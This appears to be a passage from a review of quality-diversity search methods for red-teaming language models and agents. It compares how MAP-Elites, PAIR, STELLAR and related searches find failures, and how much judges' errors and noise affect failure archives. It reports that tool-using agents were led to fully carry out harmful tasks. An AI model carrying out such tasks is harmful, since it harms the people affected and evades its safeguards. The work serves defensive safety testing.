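On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failing ones. Ranking the two by coverage alone would therefore mislead a tester who wants to find failures. Counting failing cells somewhat favours MAP-Elites, because PAIR and TAP weren't designed to cover this grid.

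GPT-5-Mini is an extreme case, with 72% coverage and no failures. But its QD-score of 213.2 is higher than the 165.8 of GPT-OSS-20B, which had 146 failing cells. Munshi and colleagues state that GPT-5-Mini had the lowest QD-score of the three models, which contradicts their table. The high score comes from 452 harmless responses with an average severity of 0.47. As in the example of the in-car assistant, subtracting the failure threshold of 0.5 from every severity reverses the ranking, giving about −13 for GPT-5-Mini and 52 for GPT-OSS-20B.

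No method pushed GPT-5-Mini above a severity of exactly 0.50, which is also odd. The listed settings weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probability scores equally. If severity is the average of these two parts, a response that both judges vote safe can't exceed 0.5, however high its probability score. The ceiling would then mean that the judges never voted a response unsafe, and a severity of 0.47 would not necessarily mean that a response was almost harmful.

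### How a defence changes the map

Munshi and colleagues also tested three defences that filter or rewrite prompts before they reach Llama-3-8B. They emphasise the share of filled cells that fail, which hardly changed. The number of failing cells, calculated here from their percentages, gives a different impression:

| Defence | Filled cells that fail | Number of failing cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 370 |
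| Filter for unusual text | 94.2% | about 310 |
| Paraphrasing | 89.0% | about 283 |
| Rewriting according to safety principles | 91.5% | about 107 |

Rewriting according to safety principles cut the number of failing cells by about 70%, but it also emptied most of the other cells, so the percentage of filled cells that failed stayed high. As Munshi and colleagues point out, none of the defences removed every failure. They also argue mathematically that no defence of this kind can remove certain regions of failure without either changing some safe prompts or treating very similar prompts very differently. Such defences can still prevent many failures. In their cell-by-cell comparison, only 27% of the cells that originally failed still did so after rewriting according to safety principles.

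### Newer models and agents

Munshi and colleagues ran smaller searches, with 3,000 queries each, on five other models. The averages below come from three runs per model.

| Model | Coverage | Failing cells (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9% | 146 ± 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 128 ± 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 95 ± 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% | 85 ± 1 |
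| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.6% | 71 ± 37 |

Results vary too much between runs to rank most of these models reliably. Claude Haiku 3.5, the oldest of the three Claude models, had the fewest failing cells, but the search also filled the fewest cells for that model. All five models had 28 failing cells in common. This doesn't prove that they share a fault, because very different prompts can fall in the same cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority.

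GPT-5-Mini, which never failed in the 15,000-query test, failed often as an agent. *T-MAP* (2026) tested it in five environments where it could use tools such as email or a file system. The agent failed only if it fully carried out a harmful task, so writing harmful text didn't count. The archive had 64 cells for combinations of risk category and style, and each search tried 300 prompts per environment.

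The paper compares a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming with a new method that also uses records of the agent's actions to improve later prompts. On average, the Rainbow-style search ended with failures in 32.5% of cells and the new method in 57.8%. These tests differ from the earlier one in their prompts, judges and definition of failure, so the results don't contradict each other. They show that a model with an empty failure map in a chat test can still fail when it has tools.

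*T-MAP* also counts how many different sequences of actions led to full harm, and warns that archive coverage "is not a definitive measure of true diversity". The new method averaged 21.8 sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for the Rainbow-style search. It also found failures in more of the 64 cells, 57.8% (about 37) compared with 32.5% (about 21). Both searches found roughly six different sequences for every ten failing cells, so the new method found more kinds of failure because it found more failures, although they were no more varied as a group.

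*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high failure rate among more recent agents. Across 75 combinations of agent and model, including some with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the overall attack success rate was 85.0%. The search keeps a quality-diversity population, but it also learns which sequences of changes to the agent's environment work best, so the 85.0% can't be credited to the population alone.

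## Does keeping variety help or hinder the search for severe failures?

A search can use each test to look for either a more severe version of a known failure or a different kind of failure. When the number of tests is fixed, a search that keeps variety has fewer left for the first purpose. It can still find a more severe failure than a fitness-only search does if the route to that failure passes through intermediate test cases, called stepping stones, that the fitness-only search discards.

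Searching for variety can also waste tests. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that when there are many possible behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its budget in regions that never lead to anything promising. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) argues that variety alone isn't enough when the space of candidates has no limits, or when the descriptor is unrelated to the behaviour the user wants. QD algorithms also reward fitness, but they still use some tests on harmless cells.

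### A proof that variety can help

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with a simple fitness-ranked population. Both algorithms pick a parent uniformly at random from the stored candidates and make one child by flipping each of the parent's *n* bits with probability 1/*n*. They start from the same number of random candidates, and the population has as many places as the archive has cells. They differ only in which candidate a child can replace, so any difference in performance must come from that rule. In the ranked population, a child replaces the least fit candidate if the child is fitter, whereas in MAP-Elites it competes only with the elite in its own cell.

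One of the two problems they studied is maximum coverage, which means choosing at most *k* sets that together cover as many elements as possible. In a small version of their example, a town has 12 avenues and 18 streets, and every avenue crosses every street, which makes 216 junctions. An inspector can check 12 of the 30 roads and wants to cover as many junctions as possible. Each avenue has 18 junctions and each street has 12, so the best choice is all 12 avenues. They cover every junction, while 12 streets would cover only 144.

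The 12 streets are a trap because small changes make the result worse. If the inspector swaps one street for an avenue, the total falls to 139, since the avenue's junctions with the other 11 streets already count. Swapping six streets brings the total back to 144, and only a swap of seven or more improves it. A mutation makes such a swap about once in 10¹⁵ children.

Filling a population with copies of the 12 streets makes it no easier to reach a better answer. Three avenues alone would be a good start towards the best answer, but they cover only 54 junctions, so they rank too low to be kept.

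MAP-Elites uses the number of chosen roads as its descriptor, so three avenues compete only with other choices of three roads, and no other three roads cover as many junctions. The search can then add one avenue at a time, flipping a single bit each time. When it reaches 12 avenues, they replace whatever was in the cell for 12 roads.

The other problem, set cover, is to find the cheapest selection that covers every element. Suppose the inspector must cover ten junctions. A visit to a single junction costs 1, and a package that covers all ten costs 2,048. The ranking puts coverage before cost, so any selection with the package outranks any selection that misses a junction. The ranked population then drops the separate visits to reduce the cost, until only the package is left. The best answer is the ten separate visits, which cost 10 in total, but to reach it from the package alone, a mutation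 would have to flip all 11 bits at once, which happens about once in 285 billion children. MAP-Elites keeps the cheapest way of covering one junction, two junctions and so on, so it can build up the ten visits one by one.

These are the general results, where O(·) describes how the expected number of tests grows with the size of the problem, leaving out constant factors:

| Problem | MAP-Elites | Fitness-ranked population |
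|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage with *n* sets, at most *k* of them chosen | At least 63% of the best value in O(*n*²(log *n* + *k*)) tests | On some examples, exponential expected time to get much above half the best value |
| Set cover with *m* elements and *n* sets | At most ln *m* + 1 times the lowest cost in O(*mn*(*m* + log *n* + log(*w*ₘₐₓ/*w*ₘᵢₙ))) tests | On some examples, exponential expected time to get below 2ᵐ⁺¹/*m* times the lowest cost |

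Here *w*ₘₐₓ and *w*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest prices of any single set. The 63% is 1 − 1/*e*, and it relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a road adds fewer new junctions the more roads the inspector has already chosen. When diminishing returns hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens to 1 − *e*^(−γ), where γ measures how closely they hold, from 0 to 1.

### From the proofs to failure search

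An expected time is an average, so a few extremely long runs can dominate it. The proofs for the ranked population start from a very unlikely event, in which one random candidate is the trap, all the others are worse, and the search then fills the population with exact copies of the trap. For set cover with 100 sets, this event has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³ in the proof, but escaping then takes 10²⁰⁰ tests on average, so the expected time is at least 10⁵⁷ tests.

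The proofs don't establish how often a typical run gets stuck, and the two examples probably differ. In the town, about 96% of random selections of 12 roads contain at least three avenues. With three or more, every swap of a street for an avenue raises the total, so most runs should find the best answer, and a restart would probably fix the rest. In the package example, almost every run should get stuck, because dropping a visit always saves money.

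The descriptors also suit these problems unusually well, because a good choice of 11 roads is one step from a good choice of 12. A tester who sorts requests by topic and tone can't assume that a severe failure in one cell is one step from a severe failure in the next. Rainbow Teaming's ablations suggest that such steps exist for harmful prompts, but nobody has proved anything comparable there. The proofs also use exact fitness values, unlike a judge model's scores.

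The test budgets also differ. With the constants from the proof, MAP-Elites needs at most about 40,000 tests on average to find the 12 avenues in a problem with only 30 bits, while a two-hour STELLAR run has about 900 tests.

The theorems also don't show that a search needs cells. Qian and colleagues point out that the known running times of MAP-Elites match those of GSEMO, an algorithm that treats the descriptor as an extra objective. Experiments have a similar gap because, according to *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023), most studies compare QD with single-objective search, and few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives or look for several peaks.

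### Recreating pictures

Some of the best-known evidence for stepping stones comes from evolved pictures. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull, although its early ancestors looked nothing like a skull. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley tried to recreate such pictures automatically with NEAT, rewarding candidates for matching the target pixel by pixel, but they succeeded only with the simplest pictures.

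Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to this task with MAP-Elites and reported that it matched the pictures far better than objective-based search. Gaier (2020), in *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models*, describes the set-up in more detail. Each candidate is a small network that calculates a pixel's brightness from its position. NEAT and MAP-Elites used the same kind of network and the same mutations, but MAP-Elites sorted its candidates by network complexity and a feature of the picture.

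NEAT's speciation protects unusual networks, but it doesn't protect a picture that matches the target badly but could lead to a good match. MAP-Elites can keep such a picture as long as no other picture in its cell matches better. Gaier calls the study preliminary and notes that novelty search alone would be unlikely to work here, because the number of possible pictures is practically unlimited and nothing would lead the search to a particular one.

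Better results alone don't prove that stepping stones caused them. In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) see a need to better understand what stepping stones do, and study this by drawing search paths as networks.

There is also another way out of the trap. Dean and Cheney, in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, kept NEAT but replaced the pixel-by-pixel comparison with a neural network that judges similarity more as people do. They tested several versions on five target pictures, with a maximum score of 1:

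| Version of NEAT | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| New similarity measure only | 0.44 |
| With extra wave-pattern inputs | 0.43 |
| With gradient steps to tune each network | 0.62 |
| With both | 0.71 |

With the old pixel comparison, NEAT got stuck early and produced simple, blurry pictures. The new measure usually led it to the right general shape, and the gradient steps produced most of the further improvement. Dean and Cheney did not run MAP-Elites, so it is unclear which remedy works better. A tester can't take gradient steps through a black-box system, but could still look for a better measure of severity.

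### STELLAR with and without a reward for variety

The safety tests of six language models by Sorokin and colleagues are part of a larger study that measures the trade-off directly. The study covers three case studies, five systems and eight language models in 18 configurations, with more than a million tests. The other two case studies cover two navigation assistants and two assistants that control car functions such as windows, lights and heating. One assistant of each kind is open-source, and BMW supplied the other.

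The fitness-only search is STELLAR. The two diversified searches are STELLAR-D, which replaces the least fit requests with random ones, and STELLAR-DS, which replaces them with requests far from the archive. Both measure distance between text embeddings and archive a new failure only if it is more than 0.2 from every archived failure.

For each replacement, STELLAR-DS draws several random requests and inserts the one furthest from the archive. The researchers call this greedy repopulation. If the archive is full of failed requests for Italian restaurants, and the draws are requests for a pizzeria, a bakery and a hospital, STELLAR-DS would probably insert the hospital request. It can compare the draws without running the system under test on them.

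The researchers also ran random testing and a combinatorial method that tries to cover the possible combinations of any four features. These are the average numbers of failures per two-hour run, calculated from the results for each language model:

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 207 | 115 | 120 | 83 | 77 |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 89 | 91 | 48 | 50 |
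| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 143 | 147 | 122 | 125 |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 56 | 50 | 57 | 25 |

STELLAR-DS found 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR on these systems. The study's abstract states that diversified search finds fewer failures, which fits these numbers better than the conclusion's claim that diversified and fitness-only search have comparable detection rates.

On BMW's car-control assistant, guided search had little advantage. STELLAR-D averaged 149 failures, STELLAR-DS 147, random testing 144 and the combinatorial method 138. The paper's text reports a significant advantage for all three guided searches when this assistant ran on GPT-4o, but random testing found more failures there (281) than STELLAR-DS did (278).

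The next table shows the share of failure clusters that equal-sized samples from each method covered.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
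| Car control, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

On average, STELLAR-DS covered as many clusters as random testing, and it found 18% to 101% more failures than random testing on the four systems in the first table. That is a better compromise than STELLAR or random testing offers. STELLAR-DS improved most on STELLAR's coverage on the open-source navigation assistant, by 11 percentage points. On the two BMW systems, STELLAR already covered 94% and 95% of clusters, which left little room for improvement.

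Greedy repopulation narrowed the gap to STELLAR only slightly. In the safety tests, it found slightly more failures than random repopulation but covered slightly fewer clusters. On the open-source car-control assistant, it found fewer failures but covered more clusters. The number of failures did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the main argument for greedy repopulation is its slightly better coverage.

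### Clusters, failure types and severity

The chance of finding a rare failure class in a full run also depends on how many failures the search finds, which a comparison of equal-sized samples leaves out. In the safety tests, STELLAR found 207 failures and STELLAR-DS found 120. If a class made up 1% of each search's failures, STELLAR would have an 88% chance of finding it at least once, and STELLAR-DS a 70% chance. For STELLAR-DS to match STELLAR, the class would have to make up about 1.7% of its failures, which is a fairly large shift. At 3%, STELLAR-DS would have a 97% chance.

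The clusters may also favour the diversified searches, because they come from embeddings of the requests and responses, and the diversified searches reward distance between request embeddings.

A cluster isn't necessarily a separate type of failure either. For BMW's car-control assistant running on GPT-5, a BMW expert reviewed 20 tests per cluster, and the researchers then merged related clusters into six types. The most common was ignoring part of a request. In another, the assistant said it had switched off the headlights when it had not. The rarest was refusing a harmless request, such as "kill the fan", probably because the assistant mistook the slang for malicious input. The expert considered all six types realistic. The analysis pooled the failures from all the searches, so it doesn't show whether the diversified searches found types that STELLAR missed.

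Most importantly for a tester who wants severe failures, these results count all failures equally, regardless of severity. The navigation tests score the wording of an answer on relevance (55%), directness (30%) and whether it offers a next step (15%), and any score below 0.75 is a failure. A correct and relevant answer that is far too wordy scores 0.70, so it counts as much as a recommendation of a restaurant that doesn't exist. The results therefore don't show whether STELLAR's extra failures are more severe than those of the diversified searches or are hundreds of minor ones.

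Some may not be failures at all. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of 0.96 for car control, but only 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms into one measure, with 1 as the best value.

### When fitness-only search finds fewer failures

Following fitness closely can reduce both the number and the variety of failures found. *DreamTest* (2026) tests reinforcement-learning agents with a model that predicts how a test will turn out, so only 50 tests per run need the real simulator. On DonkeyCar, a simulated self-driving car, a genetic algorithm guided by these predictions found 3.8 new failures per run, nearly always in a single cluster. When the same model only ranked candidates, the method found 12.2 in 4.8 clusters.

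In one environment, the genetic algorithm had settled in a region full of known failures. Less accurate models of fitness led it to more clusters, because their errors helped it drift away from that region. In other environments, the more accurate model generally covered more clusters.

Bartlett and colleagues found up to 83% more unique failures when they added variety as an objective. They grouped the records of the agents' runs into clusters and counted each cluster with a failure as one unique failure, so their figure is closer to a number of failure types than to a number of failing inputs. Their results therefore do not contradict those for STELLAR, although they may seem to, because both studies found more failure types when the search rewarded variety.

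A search can get some of this variety without an archive or a second objective. In the driving tests by Chen and colleagues, the older tool MOSAT, which combines several small mutations into larger changes, found 9 types of collision on average, while their own method found 11. MOSAT progressed quickly at first but levelled off once it had found the common types.

### A budget example

Suppose a tester has already found failure A, with a severity of 0.60. One in 20 tests near A finds a version that is 0.05 more severe, up to a maximum of 0.80. The tester doesn't yet know about failure B, which one in 100 exploratory tests finds at a severity of 0.50. Tests near B find more severe versions at the same rate and by the same amount, but B can reach 0.95.

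A fitness-only search uses every test on A. A search for variety uses half its tests on A and the other half to look for B and, once it has found B, to make it worse. Assuming average progress, the results are:

| Budget | Search | Highest severity | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests | Fitness only | 0.80 | 0% |
| 100 tests | Variety | About 0.7 | 39% |
| 1,000 tests | Fitness only | 0.80 | 0% |
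| 1,000 tests | Variety | 0.95 | 99% |

With 100 tests, fitness-only search finds the more severe failure, because A reaches its limit after about 80 tests. The search for variety has only 50 tests for A and will probably not find B at all. With 1,000 tests, the last 920 tests of fitness-only search don't make A any more severe. The search for variety finds B after about 100 exploratory tests and needs another 180 to bring it to 0.95. The search for variety overtakes fitness-only search at a total budget of about 480 tests.

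The extra tests on A are still useful if the tester wants many examples of it, for instance to retrain the system. If B could never get worse than 0.70, the search for variety would not find a more severe failure than A, however large its budget. Its only advantage would be that the tester learns about B, which matters if B needs a different repair.

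## What does a well-filled archive prove about the failures that remain?

An archive can contain entries that aren't failures, and it can miss failures that exist. Neither error is visible in the archive. A false failure fills a cell just as a real one does, and an empty cell looks the same whether the system is safe there or the search didn't find the problem.

### One false alarm can fill a cell

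MAP-Elites keeps the highest score found in each cell, so a single mistake by the judge is enough to record a false failure. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and the search tries 50 prompts in a cell that contains no real failure. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In a grid of 100 such cells, about 92 would appear to contain failures. To bring the chance below 5% per cell, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

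A false failure can also keep a real one out of the archive. If the false failure has a severity of 0.9, MAP-Elites discards a real failure with a severity of 0.7 that belongs in the same cell.

Commonly used judges have false-alarm rates about this high. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of them harmful and 992 harmless. The last column below shows the result of the 50-try calculation for four of the evaluators.

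| Evaluator | False alarms (of 992) | Missed failures (of 48) | Chance of a false failure in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 27 | 7 | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 | 64% |
| Classifier from the HarmBench benchmark | 6 | 21 | 26% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 | 90% |

The HarmBench classifier would produce the cleanest archive, but it missed almost half of the real failures. Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harm, since one person assigned the labels.

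The errors are not independent either. On one of the two models, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 responses that were not failures according to the human labels, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were misinformation. An archive built with this judge could therefore show false failures in the cells for weapons and no failures in the cells for misinformation. When errors cluster like this, fewer cells hold false failures than the calculation suggests, but retesting those cells will probably repeat the mistake.

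A search can compound a judge's errors by breeding from responses the judge wrongly flagged as failures, because the children may inherit whatever misled it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with human labels on responses to several attacks. As the attacks progressed, the share of responses that people rated harmful did not clearly rise. The judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. This was a hard test, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, and then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. But an archive of failures also consists of responses that a judge has flagged, so this result is more relevant here than a judge's accuracy on ordinary text.

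### Comparing two archives

Real failures accumulate with repeated tries too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success after 392 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set very high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods, although with a different judge. An archive may therefore have more failing cells only because each cell got more tries.

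The judge can also treat two models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge detects, and FPR is its false-alarm rate. Suppose two models both fail on half of all prompts. On the first model's responses, the judge detects 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses. On the second model's, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. Wan and colleagues found a real case in which the HarmBench classifier rated one Llama model as more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation the other, while the human labels showed little difference.

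### Lucky runs

Even with a perfect judge, an archive can contain lucky entries if the system or the simulator behaves randomly. Suppose every scenario in a cell has a true severity of 0.3, but the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 50 scores will be about 0.52 on average, above the failure threshold of 0.5.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing similar candidates until one gets a lucky score, and then only a luckier candidate can replace it. When they corrected the archives by retesting each stored candidate 512 times, MAP-Elites had a lower QD-score on a simulated walking robot than a version that filled its grid with random candidates.

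Even fairly small inflation can affect which candidate wins. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolves sequences of small language models that write code, reports that scores fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs. After averaging, the best candidate did not come from the search with the highest original score.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck, but it means testing fewer scenarios. With ten scenarios run five times each, the highest average in the example falls to about 0.37. Flageat and Cully found that repeating every test a fixed number of times can also limit exploration, because it removes unreliable candidates that could have served as stepping stones.

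Retesting only the candidates that are about to enter the archive takes far fewer tests than retesting every candidate. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, requiring a second positive result reduces the chance of a false failure after 50 tries from 92% to 12%, and requiring a third reduces it to 0.6%. On average, only two or three of the 50 candidates need a second test. However, a real failure that occurs in 30% of runs would fail the second test 70% of the time. Recording how often such a failure recurs is better than discarding it after one harmless run.

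### Archives that tolerate noise

Some QD algorithms build retesting into the search. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Extract-ME, which uses a quarter of its tests to retest candidates already in the archive. With 128 tests per generation, that is 32 retests. Extract-ME removes these candidates from the archive, retests them, and places them again according to all their results so far, so a candidate can lose its place or move to another cell. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so another can take over if one leaves. On simulated robot tasks, Extract-ME matched or beat the best of five other methods.

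Deep-Grid MAP-Elites avoids retesting candidates. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, gave each cell room for 50 candidates. Every new candidate enters its cell, replacing a random occupant if the cell is full, regardless of that occupant's score. To choose a parent, the search picks a cell at random and then favours the fitter candidates in it. A candidate that scored well by luck tends to have children that score worse or land in other cells, so its descendants gradually disappear from the cell, while candidates that perform reliably produce more children like themselves.

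In three tasks with noise in both fitness and descriptor, fewer than 20% of the elites in ordinary MAP-Elites belonged in the cell where the search had put them. With Deep-Grid, about 80% of cells were correct. The comparison is somewhat biased toward Deep-Grid, because the researchers averaged over many candidates from each deep cell but reran a single elite for MAP-Elites.

A tester would have to adapt Deep-Grid before using it to find failures. Random replacement can delete the most severe failure in a cell, so the search needs a separate log. Filling even 80 cells with 50 candidates each would take 4,000 tests, which is the whole test budget of some driving studies. Flageat and colleagues also found that Deep-Grid performs poorly when noise in the descriptor is large compared with the size of a cell. The method filters out lucky scores but doesn't correct consistent errors, so if the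 judge always mistakes a certain kind of joke for misinformation, prompts that produce such jokes will accumulate in the grid.

### Judges outside the search

To find consistent errors, a tester needs a judge that was not used in the search, because the search cannot have exploited that judge's particular weaknesses. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an evolutionary search for harmful prompts, recommends rescoring a sample with such a judge and adding human labels.

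The choice of judge can greatly change the results. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used program that scans language models for weaknesses. They compared its standard evaluators, mostly fixed rules, with a language model acting as judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers then used another model as an independent verifier to decide which evaluator to trust in each category. They report that this raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the verifier, from 72% to 89%. They also checked the verifier against human labels.

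Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from 50–60% to as low as 17%, a drop that would not occur if the judges' errors were independent.

The same study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful behaviour. If each response has a 50% chance of being a real failure, and errors are again assumed to be independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five is real. An archive with one prompt per cell can't supply several responses, so they have to come from a full log or an archive with several prompts per cell.

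People can check a random sample of the final entries. If one entry in ten in a large archive were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false entry about 96% of the time. Wan and colleagues found while labelling that a person who can't program may be unable to tell whether code would work. They advise researchers to state what they count as harmful and what expertise the annotators have.

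### Visited, failing and repaired cells

Even after a tester has removed every false entry and retrained the system on the real failures, the share of cells covered may not be a good measure of how safe the system has become. Shihab and Afrin (2026) examine how far coverage can be used this way in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, such as the solution to a maths problem. Developers use these scores to choose between solutions or to train other models.

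The search starts from a correct solution and edits it. An edit counts as a failure if it makes the final answer wrong but raises the model's overall score. Severity is the size of that rise, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program checks the final answer against the known one, so it makes far fewer errors than a judge that has to recognise harm. The archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five families of edit and five sizes.

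Shihab and Afrin distinguish between visited, failing and repaired cells. Visited cells count towards coverage, and failing cells count towards failure coverage. A cell is repaired if, after retraining, no possible candidate in it can exceed a stated severity.

It is much harder to show that a cell has been repaired than to show that the search visited it or found a failure there. Training on one failure from a cell doesn't guarantee that the cell is repaired, because other candidates in it may still fail. A new search that finds no failures in the cell is good evidence of repair, but a more thorough search might find one.

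The number of failing cells can also be misleading. On one reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found failures in 10 of 25 cells, and the largest score rise was 0.294. On another, from the RLHFlow project, it found failures in all 25 cells, but the largest rise was only 0.005. The second model looks worse only because any rise above zero counted as a failure.

On a third model, Skywork-o1, the search found no failures because the researchers' program couldn't read the model's scores and recorded zero every time. They excluded the result, but the archive alone would have looked like that of a perfectly robust model.

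### What the repaired share can bound

Suppose a share ρ of the cells has been through a valid repair, and no candidate in them now exceeds a severity of ε. Let *U* be the highest severity in the other cells before retraining, and ζ the largest increase that retraining causes there. Shihab and Afrin prove three bounds:

- The average over all cells of each cell's worst severity is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)(*U* + ζ).
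- The share of cells with a severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ.
- The worst severity anywhere is at most the larger of ε and *U* + ζ.

For example, suppose 96 of 100 cells are repaired to a severity of at most 0.02. Nothing is known about the other four, so the tester assumes each has the maximum severity of 1. The average severity is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.06, and at most 4% of cells exceed 0.02. But the worst cell could still have a severity of 1, so there is no useful bound on it.

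Repairing more cells doesn't improve that last bound until the worst cell is among them. If every cell has the same severity and retraining reduces it to zero in all but one, the worst severity is unchanged. This can happen with 2 cells or with 2 million, so no formula based only on the share of cells repaired can guarantee that the worst severity has fallen.

The average also gives every cell the same weight. If the four unrepaired cells received half of all real requests, the bound on the usage-weighted average would be 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51. Shihab and Afrin give a weighted version of the bound.

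The researchers illustrate the difference with a simulated grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity. After MAP-Elites searched the grid, they repaired every cell it had found by setting the severity to 0.017. The last column shows the worst severity one might expect if it fell in proportion to the share of unrepaired cells.

| Tests | Cells repaired | Worst severity left | Proportional guess |
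|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0 |

Between 500 and 1,000 tests, the search covered more than a quarter of the grid without reaching the worst remaining cell. At 96% coverage, the average severity was at most 0.04, but one cell still had a severity of 0.62. The simulation doesn't show how often real systems behave like this, because the researchers chose the severities and imposed the repairs by hand.

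### Distance to the nearest tested failure

To limit the worst case, a tester needs to know how far any possible failure can be from one that the tester has checked, and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin express this in their metric-cover theorem:

worst remaining severity ≤ ε + *L* × *r*

ε is the highest severity among the checked examples after retraining. The covering radius *r* is the greatest distance from any possible failure to the nearest checked example. *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If ε is 0.02, *L* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, no failure can have a severity above 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12.

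If the measured severities could be too low by up to ν, the bound becomes ε + ν + *L* × *r*, where ε is now the highest measured severity. Judge error (ν) and gaps in coverage (*L* × *r*) therefore add up, and reducing one doesn't reduce the other.

The theorem is hard to apply to language models. The distance has to compare complete inputs, including the maths problem and the exact wording of the edit, so two edits with the same label in the same cell may still be far apart. If changing one word can turn a safe response into a severe failure, *L* may be so large that the bound exceeds 1.

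Shihab and Afrin put rough numbers from the Qwen archive into the formula. They measured distance by an edit's family and size, and estimated *L* as 0.46 from the differences they observed. With 20 of the 25 cells checked, one whole family was still missing, so *r* was 1 and the result was 0.02 + 0.46 = 0.48, higher than any severity the search had found before retraining. With all 25 checked, *r* fell to 0 and the result to 0.02.

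They stress that neither number is a guarantee. The true *L* could be larger than the observed one, and a radius of zero between cells doesn't mean the tester has checked every edit within them. They also assigned a severity of zero to cells where the search had found no failure, and did not bound the harm that retraining might do elsewhere.

### Equal budgets on a small grid

Shihab and Afrin also compared MAP-Elites with simpler searches on the Qwen model, allowing each method 45 tests per maths problem. They later ran a similar comparison on 54 problems and averaged the largest score rise on each problem.

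| Search | Failing cells, first comparison | Failing cells, second comparison | Average largest rise, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Exhaustive | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Single-objective | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |

Exhaustive search did best overall, which is unsurprising because with only 25 cells it can try each one and still have 20 tests left per problem. Random search visits about 21 of the 25 cells per problem and can reach the others on later problems. MAP-Elites starts with one edit from each family and then changes the family or the size one step at a time, so it spends some tests returning to earlier cells.

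Stepping stones were also largely unnecessary, because the program could produce an edit for any cell directly. Exhaustive search is impossible in a grid with a million cells, or in one where a tester can't tell in advance which cell an input will land in. The experiment doesn't show which method would do best in such grids.

Single-objective search had the fewest failing cells in both comparisons and the smallest average rise in the second. Concentrating on the highest score can therefore be a poor strategy even in a very small grid.

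### Varied failures as training data

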